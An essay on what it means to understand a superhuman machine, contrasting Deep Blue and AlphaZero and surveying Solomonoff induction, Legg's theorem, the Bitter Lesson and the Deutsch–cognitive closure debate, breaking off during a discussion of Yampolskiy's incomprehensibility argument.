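# Can a superhuman machine be understood, and should its abilities be described by function?

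## What it would mean to understand a superhuman machine

A superhuman machine is one that clearly outperforms the best humans at some kind of work. Such machines have played board games for decades. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer from IBM, beat the reigning world champion Garry Kasparov over six games by 3.5 points to 2.5. Deep Blue only just meets the definition because its margin was so narrow, but its successors meet it easily.

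Deep Blue was a narrow superhuman machine, one that could only play chess. A general superhuman machine, which remains hypothetical, would outperform the best people in nearly all cognitive work, from scientific research to negotiation. A general method can still produce narrow machines. In 2017 the company DeepMind used a single training method, AlphaZero, to produce superhuman players of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). But it trained a separate player for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, the one trained for chess cannot play Go well.

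People have long asked whether they could ever understand a general superhuman machine, and much of the disagreement comes from using the word "understand" in different ways. Chess is useful for clarifying the word because Deep Blue and AlphaZero both play better than any human, yet engineers built them in nearly opposite ways.

### Hand-written programs and trained networks

People wrote Deep Blue by hand. In *Deep Blue* (2001), its designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe a search, which tries out sequences of moves, and an evaluation function, which scores each resulting position. The score is essentially a sum. The machine's chess chips recognise roughly 8,000 patterns, such as a particular piece on a particular square or a bishop shut in by its own pawns, and each pattern adds or subtracts some value. The designers chose most of the patterns and most of the values, with advice from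 grandmasters. Slides on the chip for the Hot Chips engineering conference state the aim of including every evaluation term from the chess books, then adding terms for every known weakness of chess computers.

A neural network is a different sort of program. Its designers lay out a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, but leave open the numbers to multiply by, called weights. A large network has millions or billions of them. A training procedure starts with random weights, measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network does its task. Nobody chose the individual weights or can say offhand what a given one is for.

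AlphaZero's chess player combines such a network with a search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the procedure. The network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each possible move (p) and a forecast of the final result (v), on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The search uses both to decide which lines of play to explore, and then picks a move. The program played 44 million games of chess against itself, while the training procedure adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity:

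(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game, π gives the share of the search devoted to each move, θ is the list of weights, and c is a constant. (z − v)² is large when the network forecasts the result badly, and −π · log p is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search favoured. The remaining term keeps the weights from growing too large. The designers supplied the rules of chess but no guidance on how to play well. After nine hours of training on several thousand specialised chips, the program played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program with a hand-crafted evaluation function. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

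### Formal proofs and proof checkers

A formal proof is a proof that a person or program has written out in enough detail for a simple program to check every step. Each line either is an axiom, a statement accepted at the start, or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule.

The equation 2 + 2 = 4 follows from the definition of addition. If S(n) is the number after n, two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Since 2 is S(S(0)), applying the second rule twice turns 2 + 2 into S(S(2 + 0)). The first rule turns that into S(S(2)), which is 4.

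A proof checker is a program that goes down such a list and accepts or rejects each line. It only compares symbols, so its code can be short enough for people to inspect thoroughly. Anyone who trusts the checker can then accept a million-line proof that no person has read. The checker cannot check whether the statement at the end is the one that people cared about. For a proof about a machine, somebody has to write a specification, which is a precise statement of the property the machine should have.

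### Five senses of "understand"

Specialists already use the word "understand" differently according to their jobs. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists several uses in software security: a reverse engineer understands a program by recovering its structure, a verifier by proving that it has some property, and an operator by knowing what has happened and what to do next. Five senses of the word matter for superhuman machines.

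Understanding the principles means knowing why a kind of design works, as an engineer knows why engines work. Understanding the mechanism means knowing what the parts of one particular machine do and how they produce its behaviour. Predicting the actions means saying what the machine will do next. Checking the outputs means establishing that an answer is right after the machine has given it. Guaranteeing a property means establishing that the machine will always, or never, do something in any situation. Both of these last two are forms of verification, and a person may be able to do either without knowing how the machine works inside.

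The two chess machines come out as follows.

| Sense | Deep Blue | AlphaZero (chess) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the principles | Yes | Yes, in outline |
| Knowing the mechanism | Yes, part by part | Only in fragments |
| Predicting the actions | No | No |
| Checking the outputs | For some moves | For the same moves |
| Guaranteeing a property | Legal play, but not victory | Legal play, but not victory |

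### Principles and mechanism

Deep Blue's designers understood the principles behind it. A machine that looks far enough ahead and scores the resulting positions sensibly will find good moves. The designers could also give reasons for the details. For instance, they made the search go deeper along some lines than others after an earlier machine of theirs lost a correspondence game to a human, Mike Valvo, who had plainly looked much further ahead.

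The principle behind AlphaZero is also fairly easy to state. Looking ahead improves on the network's first guess at a move, and training moves the network towards the improved choice, so the next search starts from a better guess. Experts were less sure which kind of search suits chess. For at least four decades the strongest programs had used alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and skips lines that cannot affect the result. Many believed it was inherently superior. AlphaZero instead averages its scores over many lines. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging may let the network's errors cancel out, whereas alpha-beta carries the largest errors up to the final decision. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact, and most specialists had not expected the method to work, so it seems about right to say that AlphaZero is understood "in outline".

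The machines differ most in mechanism. Campbell and colleagues explain one small part of Deep Blue, the table that scores rooks on files (the columns of the board). The chip looks up a value from five facts: whether an enemy pawn stands on the file, which of four kinds of obstruction applies, whether the player has a pawn of his own there, whether zero, one or two of his rooks stand clear of his own pawns, and how central the file is, on a scale of four. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries for each side, and a chess player can read any of them and disagree with it. As a refinement, a rook behind a pawn that can capture an enemy pawn gets about half the value of an unblocked file, because the pawn may soon be out of the way. The designers report that this feature was critically important in game 2 of the 1997 match.

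The team could know what every part was for without knowing whether every part was right. Balancing the values of 8,000 features against each other was hard, and when the team ran an automatic tuning tool on the values for pawns sheltering the king, they found that the hand-set numbers were systematically too low.

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes from its internal numbers, because a network like AlphaZero has no readable table of rooks on files. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found that many human chess concepts can be reconstructed from AlphaZero's internal numbers. They describe their results as "far from a complete understanding" and note that their method shows correlation, not causation.

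### Prediction

Nobody could predict either machine move by move, even though one program was written by hand. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) observe in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* that Deep Blue's programmers "necessarily sacrificed their ability to predict" its specific play. The sacrifice was necessary because anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move unaided could play those moves against Kasparov and do as well as Deep Blue did. None of the designers could play at that level, so none of them could always predict its moves.

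In its longer searches, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position a second, without sleeping, would need around 700 years to follow the search for a single move. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, so the same person could follow a one-minute search in about eight weeks, not counting the time needed to work through the whole network by hand for each position. Even rerunning Deep Blue on the same position might not produce the same move, because its processors worked in parallel and small differences in timing could change the course of the search.

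Designers can fail to predict what a machine will do and still be able to explain it afterwards, as happened in the first game of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that Deep Blue was losing and was working out a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to a completely different one. According to *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* in The Conversation, a designer attributed the move to a bug that made the program play at random when it failed to select any of the moves it had analysed. Kasparov took the move for deep strategy. The team hadn't foreseen it, but they could find its cause because they had written the program, and they fixed the bug before game 2. Similarly odd behaviour in a trained network might not be traceable to a faulty line of code.

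### Checking and guaranteeing

A person can check a chess move by looking at the move and the board, without knowing which machine chose it. If a machine claims a forced checkmate in two moves, a patient beginner can go through every reply and confirm it. For positions with five or fewer pieces, including kings and pawns, exhaustive databases record whether the side to move loses, so a person can look up whether a move loses a game that could have been won or drawn. No such database covers the middle of the game, where a strong player may dislike a move and the machine may still be right. The best evidence there is the machine's record of results, which supports trusting its moves in general but doesn't confirm any particular move.

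Whether a machine's behavior can be guaranteed depends heavily on the property in question. One such property is never playing an illegal move in chess. Deep Blue's move generator is a fixed grid of circuitry, with one cell for each square, that works out the possible moves from the rules. An engineer could try to prove that it never produces any others. A similar proof is possible for AlphaZero, even though its network's weights are inscrutable. The network spreads its probabilities over 4,672 encoded chess moves, most of them illegal in any given position. A hand-written step then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest. A proof about that step and the rules it applies would hold for any weights.

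Playing at a superhuman level doesn't mean a machine "never loses." Deep Blue lost the first game of the match. Silver and colleagues' program was unbeaten in 100 games against Stockfish, which is good evidence of strength but has no bearing on whether a losing line exists.

Even the guarantee of legal play is conditional. Dykstra describes a proof as evidence "within a model and set of assumptions", and one assumption here is that the hardware does what its design specifies. The first chess chips for Deep Blue arrived in 1995 with a number of problems, and the team needed a revised version. Software can fail in a similar way. The designers would surely have taken for granted that the program only plays moves it has analysed, but the bug in game 1 broke that property, even though people had written the program themselves. Legal play is also unusually easy to specify, because everybody agrees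 on what a legal move is. For a machine that runs a laboratory or advises a government, somebody would first have to write the equivalent of the rules of chess.

### Two questions

It is an open question whether humans could understand a machine far more capable than they are, or at least verify what it does. Another is whether its abilities are better described by what it can bring about than by the disputed word "intelligence".

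Whether we understand a machine depends on what we mean by "understand". It is fair to say that we understand Deep Blue and don't understand AlphaZero if we mean their mechanisms. It is wrong if we mean predicting their moves, which we can't do for either machine, or knowing that they will play legally, which we could prove for both. The same confusion can affect arguments about general superhuman machines. *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, answers "Probably", because when AI systems work they work for reasons, and people can discover reasons. That is a claim about principles and mechanism. Someone who replies that a person could never follow a mind much better than their own may be thinking of prediction, so both claims could be right.

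## Whether intelligence rests on principles simple enough to learn

A few laws of physics cover every engine, so an engineer can understand how engines work without studying each one. Nobody knows whether intelligence also rests on a few principles. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, suspected that it does. He estimated that building a machine as capable as a person would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", and expected the breakthroughs in theory to come before the big engineering effort. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who study the evolution of the mind, compare human intelligence to a Swiss army knife, with separate tools for the separate problems our ancestors faced.

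Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) ask in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, or are necessarily a collection of special cases. If a few principles are enough, a single breakthrough could bring human-level AI with little warning, and people might be able to design machines far above the human level that are transparent enough to be demonstrably safe. If not, AI would probably advance gradually, through black-box methods, and be too complicated for proofs or control in advance.

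The word "efficient" matters here because theorists already have simple algorithms for general learning that would be far too slow to use or that no computer could run.

### Solomonoff induction

The best known of these is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It relies on a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest program has to contain a copy of the tosses.

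Simple strings are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of n − k bits or fewer, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Switching to another programming language changes K, the length of a string's shortest program, by no more than a fixed amount that is the same for all strings. No algorithm can compute K for every string.

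Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol in a sequence by combining every computable hypothesis about where the sequence comes from. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the mathematics. Each hypothesis i gives a probability μᵢ(x) to the symbols seen so far, and has a starting weight w(i). Simpler hypotheses get larger weights, and the weights add up to at most 1. The combined probability is

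M(x) = Σ w(i) · μᵢ(x)

As symbols come in, hypotheses that gave them a low probability lose weight. This method follows Occam's razor, since simple hypotheses start with more weight, and Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the evidence.

The method comes with a strong guarantee, which takes one line to prove. The sum M(x) includes the term w(i) · μᵢ(x), so it can't be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms gives

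−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i)

A standard measure of prediction error is −log₂ of the probability assigned to what actually happened, which is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. So the method's total error exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w(i). If the best hypothesis started with a weight of one in a million, not knowing in advance which hypothesis was best adds at most 20 bits to the method's total error, however long the sequence runs.

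Salamon and colleagues point out that general learning algorithms of this kind fit easily into 100 lines of Python. They count this as evidence that intelligence has at least some intelligible structure. But these algorithms would need infinite computing power, so their simplicity doesn't show whether anything equally general and simple could run on a real machine.

They also cite a result that comes a little closer to a usable program. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes a single algorithm that solves any precisely specified problem. It spends a tenth of its time searching through all possible proofs for ones that show that some program solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the case in hand, and the rest running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. This takes at most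 five times as long as the lowest limit that can be proved for any program, plus some extra terms. One of these terms roughly doubles with every bit in the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, Hutter's bound on the number of extra steps has more than 300 digits.

### No Free Lunch and Blum's theorem

David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem (1996) shows that no learner does well in every possible world. Suppose a learner has seen some examples labelled 0 or 1 and has to label a new one. For every possible world where the right label is 0, there is another that matches it on everything seen so far but where the right label is 1. Averaged over all possible worlds, every learner is therefore right half the time, the same as random guessing.

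People and machines do learn, so the actual world must be unusual. Salamon and colleagues conclude that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share some regularity that it can exploit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for such a regularity in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They observe that almost all of Wolpert's possible worlds are incompressible, like the coin tosses, whereas neural networks can greatly compress the labels in real datasets. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained computer-vision networks on them. The networks still learned patterns that held for new data. Even language models (networks that predict text) with random, untrained weights assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than to complex ones.

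This is good evidence that a general preference for simplicity can achieve a lot. The evidence may overstate how regular the world is, since people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, proved in 1967, has less bearing on the question. It establishes that some problems have no fastest program, because for any program that solves one of them, another is much faster on nearly all inputs. Hutter's algorithm avoids this problem by ignoring programs that come without a proof of correctness. Salamon and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that some physical processes have no shortcut, so that the fastest way to predict them is to let them run. That idea is closer to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility", which they also mention. But even if Wolfram is right, that would limit what any intelligence could predict, and the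 intelligence itself could still work on simple principles.

### Brains and the verdict of 2010

If intelligence rests on a few principles, animals could evolve to be more intelligent by growing more of the brain structures they already have, just as engineers speed up a parallel computer by adding more of the same circuits. If it rests on special cases, each new ability would have to evolve separately. Salamon and colleagues compare this second possibility to a phone book, since no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan directory will produce the numbers in the second half.

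Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats, and across species. Salamon and colleagues count this as evidence for simple principles, although a bigger brain might just have room for more tricks. Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses). The last common ancestor of humans and cephalopods resembled a flatworm, so complex learning seems fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system. The nervous system itself may have been a fluke. Creatures who can wonder about it exist only on planets where it evolved, so its presence on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily.

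Some of their evidence suggests that intelligence does not rest on simple principles. People are very good at seeing and finding their way around but bad at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that evolution produces specific skills more readily than general ones. Human culture has advanced through general inventions like the scientific method, but also through specific ones like potato farming. By 2010, AI had likewise produced both general tools, such as Bayesian networks (a way of reasoning with probabilities), and special tricks, such as Google's PageRank.

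Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence, which they call extremely preliminary, "weakly" suggests that methods for designing AI are relatively intelligible. Their assessment seems about right, because most of the evidence is consistent with either view.

### What large neural networks changed

Since then, large trained networks have overtaken hand-designed systems in most of AI. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, gave an influential explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use ever cheaper computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for example, programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Computer vision researchers used to design detectors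 for edges and other features by hand, but later replaced them with networks that learn their own.

Sutton treats Deep Blue's win over Kasparov as a victory for search over human knowledge, but Deep Blue also relied on patterns its designers chose by hand. AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, is a better example.

The second part of Sutton's lesson is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent things like space and objects, and build in only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself. If he is right, McCarthy and the Swiss-army-knife camp were each partly right, because the methods of learning are few and general but the knowledge they produce consists of a huge number of particulars. Salamon and colleagues had hoped that simple principles would make transparent machines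 possible, but people mostly can't understand what is inside large networks, even though the networks have fairly simple designs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also offers some direct evidence on whether recent progress came from a few ideas or from many tricks. The team trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much computation each one saved. Most reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Two changes seem to have mattered far more at large scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time, to Transformers, which can relate any piece of a passage directly to earlier ones. The other was a better balance between the size of the network and the amount of training text.

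By their estimate, these two changes made up 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for at 2023 levels of computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale. The switch to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain and the better balance a 3.7-fold gain, out of a total of 3,360-fold. These numbers are uncertain because the team extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million weights, and their total falls well short of an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Even if a few ideas did produce most of the gains, that doesn't mean anyone knows why those ideas work so well.

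Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect people to develop a theory like those in physics, which would predict averages and overall trends without following every weight. They admit that engineers still train networks with methods found mostly by trial and error. But researchers know the exact equations by which a network learns and can record every weight at every step, so the obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access.

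Parts of such a theory already work. Engineers have to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Theorists worked out how to scale networks so that the best rate for a small, cheap network is also nearly the best for a much wider one. There are also hints of general laws. For instance, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise.

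Other parts of the theory are missing. A network's error falls in a regular way as the network, its data and its computing power grow, but no theory can reliably predict how steeply in realistic settings. Sceptics say that if a theory existed, decades of work would have found it. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting networks are recent and that the major sciences also took decades to develop. Their optimism is unsurprising, since they are working on such a theory, but the partial successes are real.

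### Four reasons for optimism

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that we should expect intelligence to turn out to be understandable, and gives four reasons.

People who declare things beyond understanding have a poor record. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to belief in a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. Biochemistry later explained much of what had seemed to need one. That record is a good reason not to give up early, though some claims of impossibility have held up. For example, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

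Another reason is that intelligence has regularities. Fire burns in similar ways in many places, and long before chemistry this was a clue that there was something general to learn about it. Similarly, more or less the same genes produced the brains that chipped handaxes and those that built nuclear reactors. If every task needed its own principles, people would have needed a brain area specialized for nuclear reactors before they could build one. This is a strong argument that different tasks share some machinery, but we can't infer from it how complicated that machinery is.

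The page also argues that science should be able to learn much more about human minds than it has so far. A mother can predict her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, so there must be structure in it that nobody has yet made explicit. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests that a stable calculation is producing it. Both examples show that behaviour is regular, but they are weaker evidence that a person could follow the calculation, since a mother can predict her child without knowing how she does it.

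The page gives most weight to the progress researchers have already made. Computer science and probability theory have precise answers to questions that once sounded purely philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. The page calls such questions "solved" and cites Solomonoff's weighting of hypotheses as an example. "Solved" may be too strong, since Sterkenburg criticizes the claim that Solomonoff's theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor. The page also cites Deep Blue, though it is a narrow example.

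The page also concedes that there may be no short, complete description of how a language model like ChatGPT works, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network. It compares this to a burning log. People may never be able to predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float off to the west, but they know what fire is and how to use it.

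### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff induction is simple and completely general, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a program that computers can run might be nearly as good, and proved that any such program must be complex.

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next symbol. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. There is no limit on its time, memory or data. The complexity of a sequence is again the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity n or less must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

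The proof starts by building an infinite sequence that a given predictor p gets wrong at every symbol. The first symbol is the opposite of p's first prediction, and each later symbol is the opposite of what p predicts from the symbols before it. If p predicts 0 at the start and afterwards always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 101010….

Call the defeating sequence ω. To print it, a program needs only a copy of p and a few fixed instructions for reversing its guesses. So for some constant c, which is the same for every predictor,

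K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. It can't learn ω, so the complexity of ω must be more than n. Putting the two together gives n < K(p) + c, or

K(p) > n − c

Sterkenburg traces this kind of argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize inductive reasoning. The argument also shows why no computer can run Solomonoff induction. If one could, the same construction would produce a computable sequence that Solomonoff induction never learned, which is impossible because it learns every computable sequence.

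Legg then used the theorem to prove something like Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. In any such system that can express claims about predictors, once n passes some threshold, nobody can prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence of complexity n or less. If somebody could prove this for a very large n, a short program could go through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor that the proof was about. Apart from some fixed instructions, this program only has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. So the predictor's complexity would be at most about log₂ n, but the theorem requires it to be about n, which is far larger.

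Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system. He concludes that researchers can't discover extremely powerful predictors mathematically, and that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### What the theorem leaves open

A predictor can be complex in Kolmogorov's sense and still work on a simple principle, so Legg's theorem is less discouraging for anyone hoping to understand intelligence than it sounds. Legg's own paper describes such a predictor, which learns every sequence of complexity n or less by running all programs of up to n bits side by side. It has one built-in number, h, which is how many of those programs go on printing forever. It waits until h programs have printed enough symbols, then picks one that agrees with the data so far and copies its next symbol. Once enough data has come in, only programs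 that print the right sequence still agree.

Anyone who has read that paragraph understands the predictor's principles. Nearly all of the predictor's complexity is in the number h, which takes about n bits to write down and which no general method can calculate.

More importantly, the theorem is about learning every sequence up to a given complexity, and the sequences that force a predictor to be complex take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg shows that one small, fixed predictor can learn any sequence for which some program, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth symbol. For the 300th symbol, this limit allows about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the processes that people care about stay within the limit, they produce none of the sequences that require a complex predictor.

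This doesn't prove that efficient intelligence is simple, because Legg's small predictor is far too slow to be practical. For each guess, it runs every program up to the length of the data so far and gives each an exponentially growing number of steps. Legg suggests that a realistic theory would have to limit both the sequences and the predictors, and consider how quickly a predictor learns, which he calls a much harder problem to analyse. The question from 2010 is therefore still open, and the answer probably depends on how regular the world is. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues give some reason to think it is regular enough for fairly simple methods to achieve a lot.

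### Simple rules and complicated results

Even if the principles of learning are simple, what a machine learns can be very complicated. For example, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that AlphaZero's training procedure and the rules of its games are both easy to describe. A short program could therefore produce AlphaZero's weights, so by Kolmogorov's measure they contain very little information. Yet the finished network is large and plays at a superhuman level, so it seems wrong to say that it has learned almost nothing.

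The puzzle arises because Kolmogorov complexity ignores the time a program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules fit in a couple of sentences, but they produce many kinds of moving objects, which collide and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict everything just by applying the rules. An observer with less would do better to learn what the different objects are and how each behaves, which takes a much longer description than the rules. Finzi and colleagues call the structure that a limited observer can extract "epiplexity", and propose ways to measure it.

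People are limited observers too. Someone could read the whole of AlphaZero's training program in an afternoon and still have no idea why the network selects one chess move over another. A language model has even more to explain, because its weights also encode facts and habits of speech from an enormous amount of human writing. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory wouldn't fully explain all this. They compare it to physics and leave the study of what particular networks have learned to interpretability research, which they compare to biology.

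## Whether human minds have a limit on what they can comprehend

Even if researchers could write down everything a network has learned, people might not be able to understand it. The explanation could be too long, or it could rely on ideas that no human can form. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such ideas exist.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks there is no limit on what human minds can comprehend. He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything any other being could. He gave his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (episode *David Deutsch*).

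Deutsch starts with hardware. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. With enough tape and time, it can run any program that any known computer can run. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules, so Deutsch concludes that brains differ from other computers only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that technology to speed up their own thinking.

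The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. Apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics, and he thinks extraterrestrials might likewise comprehend something that people can't, because their brains suit concepts that ours lack. Deutsch replies that any specialised part of a brain only takes in signals and sends out others, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job for a person born without that part. He also guesses that somebody could transfer a human mind's program into an ape's brain, although he thinks doing so would be highly immoral.

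Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults fall in the lowest band of a national literacy survey and can't add up a bank deposit slip. It seems odd to claim that they could all explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that for most of them the obstacle is software, meaning that they haven't acquired certain skills, just as most English speakers haven't learned Mandarin, but would have in other circumstances. Patel then cited identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might explain the correlation, which is hard to test and seems strained. But even if Patel is right that people differ from birth in how easily they learn, it doesn't follow that some ideas are beyond everyone.

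The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is from running a program to understanding it. Someone could spend weeks calculating AlphaZero's network by hand and arrive at an excellent move without knowing why it was good. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares such a person to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions but doesn't know the language. If there is any understanding in these cases, it belongs to the person and the written material together.

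So Deutsch also needs to claim that, in software, making explanations is a single general ability that a creature either has or lacks. Patel doubted this because a cat can work out that jumping on a door handle opens the door. That looks like a limited form of creativity, and human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch thinks the cat is running a sophisticated program from its genes. In the same way, a wolf can dodge trees it has never seen before, but it can't tell a story about doing so. Nobody understands human creativity well enough to say who is right.

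### Cognitive closure and quality superintelligence

The opposing view is usually called cognitive closure, a name the philosopher Colin McGinn gave it in 1989. A mind is cognitively closed to something if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so a monkey may grasp what a rat can't. McGinn argued that there is an explanation of how brains produce consciousness, and that it involves nothing supernatural, but that people are probably closed to it.

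Every other species seems unable to understand a great deal, so it would be surprising if humans could understand everything. Deutsch's best reply is that computers do have a threshold between limited and general ability. An adding machine can only add, but a few more features turn it into a general-purpose computer, and further improvements add only speed and memory.

Another commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. Human memory is finite, and people can't wipe their brains and load new programs, so they may be stuck with some built-in ways of thinking. The limit on how much they can remember would then also limit which theories they can entertain. This is a good objection to claims about the unaided brain, but a weaker one to claims about people who can use paper and computers.

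Evidence of a limit is hard to find, because nobody can give an example of a thought that people can't think. A superhuman machine might provide indirect evidence by producing inventions that plainly work but that nobody can explain, even after long study. But the same thing would happen if explanations existed and people hadn't had time to find them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a machine could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees. Deutsch in effect denies that a quality superintelligence can exist.

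Bostrom also distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it can do by first building something better. Any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so they have the same indirect reach, and humans share it if they can build any of them. Much of Deutsch's case concerns indirect reach, because he lets people add hardware to their brains. Whether people as they are now could follow a superhuman machine is a question about direct reach, and Deutsch's argument gives much less reason to think they could.

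### The arithmetic of "in principle"

A person who reads one line of an explanation a minute, for 2,000 hours a year over a 40-year career, will read 60 × 2,000 × 40 = 4.8 million lines. At that rate, no one could finish an explanation of ten million lines in a career, however clear each line was. But if the explanation can be split into parts that make sense separately, 100 people reading 100,000 lines each would finish it in ten months.

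Long mathematical proofs often exceed what a person can hold in mind at once, so mathematicians break them into smaller results called lemmas. Someone checking one lemma needs to know what the others state but can skip their proofs. Engineers divide large programs in the same way, so a programmer can use a component after reading a page about what it does.

An explanation divides badly if every part depends on every other part. Suppose that each of n readers also needs a 1,000-line summary of everyone else's part. Each then has to read

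10,000,000 / n + 1,000 × (n − 1) lines

With 100 readers, this is 199,000 lines each, or about 20 months' work. With 1,000 readers, it is just over a million lines each, or more than eight years' work. In this example, 100 is the best number of readers, and recruiting more slows the work down.

Trained networks may well be closer to this second case, since the machinery behind a single behaviour could be spread across the network. Even when readers can divide the explanation cleanly among themselves, none of them has followed all of it. That hardly matters if they only want to check that every line is correct. To understand how the machine works, someone must also find a shorter account of how the parts fit together, and such an account may not exist.

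### Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people will never understand some decisions of a superintelligent machine. He claims that for some decisions the machine can't give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that for some decisions no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He supports these claims with several arguments, some much stronger than others.

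He begins with a network that approves or rejects mortgages based on 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 facts and every weight would be accurate but useless. An explanation naming only the top two facts would be clear, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

This is a real problem, but complete accuracy is a very strict standard. Suppose two facts put an applicant ten points above the threshold for approval, and the other 98 facts together can subtract at most six. Then the two facts fully explain why the network approved the loan, though not the exact score. Only some decisions can be explained this way.

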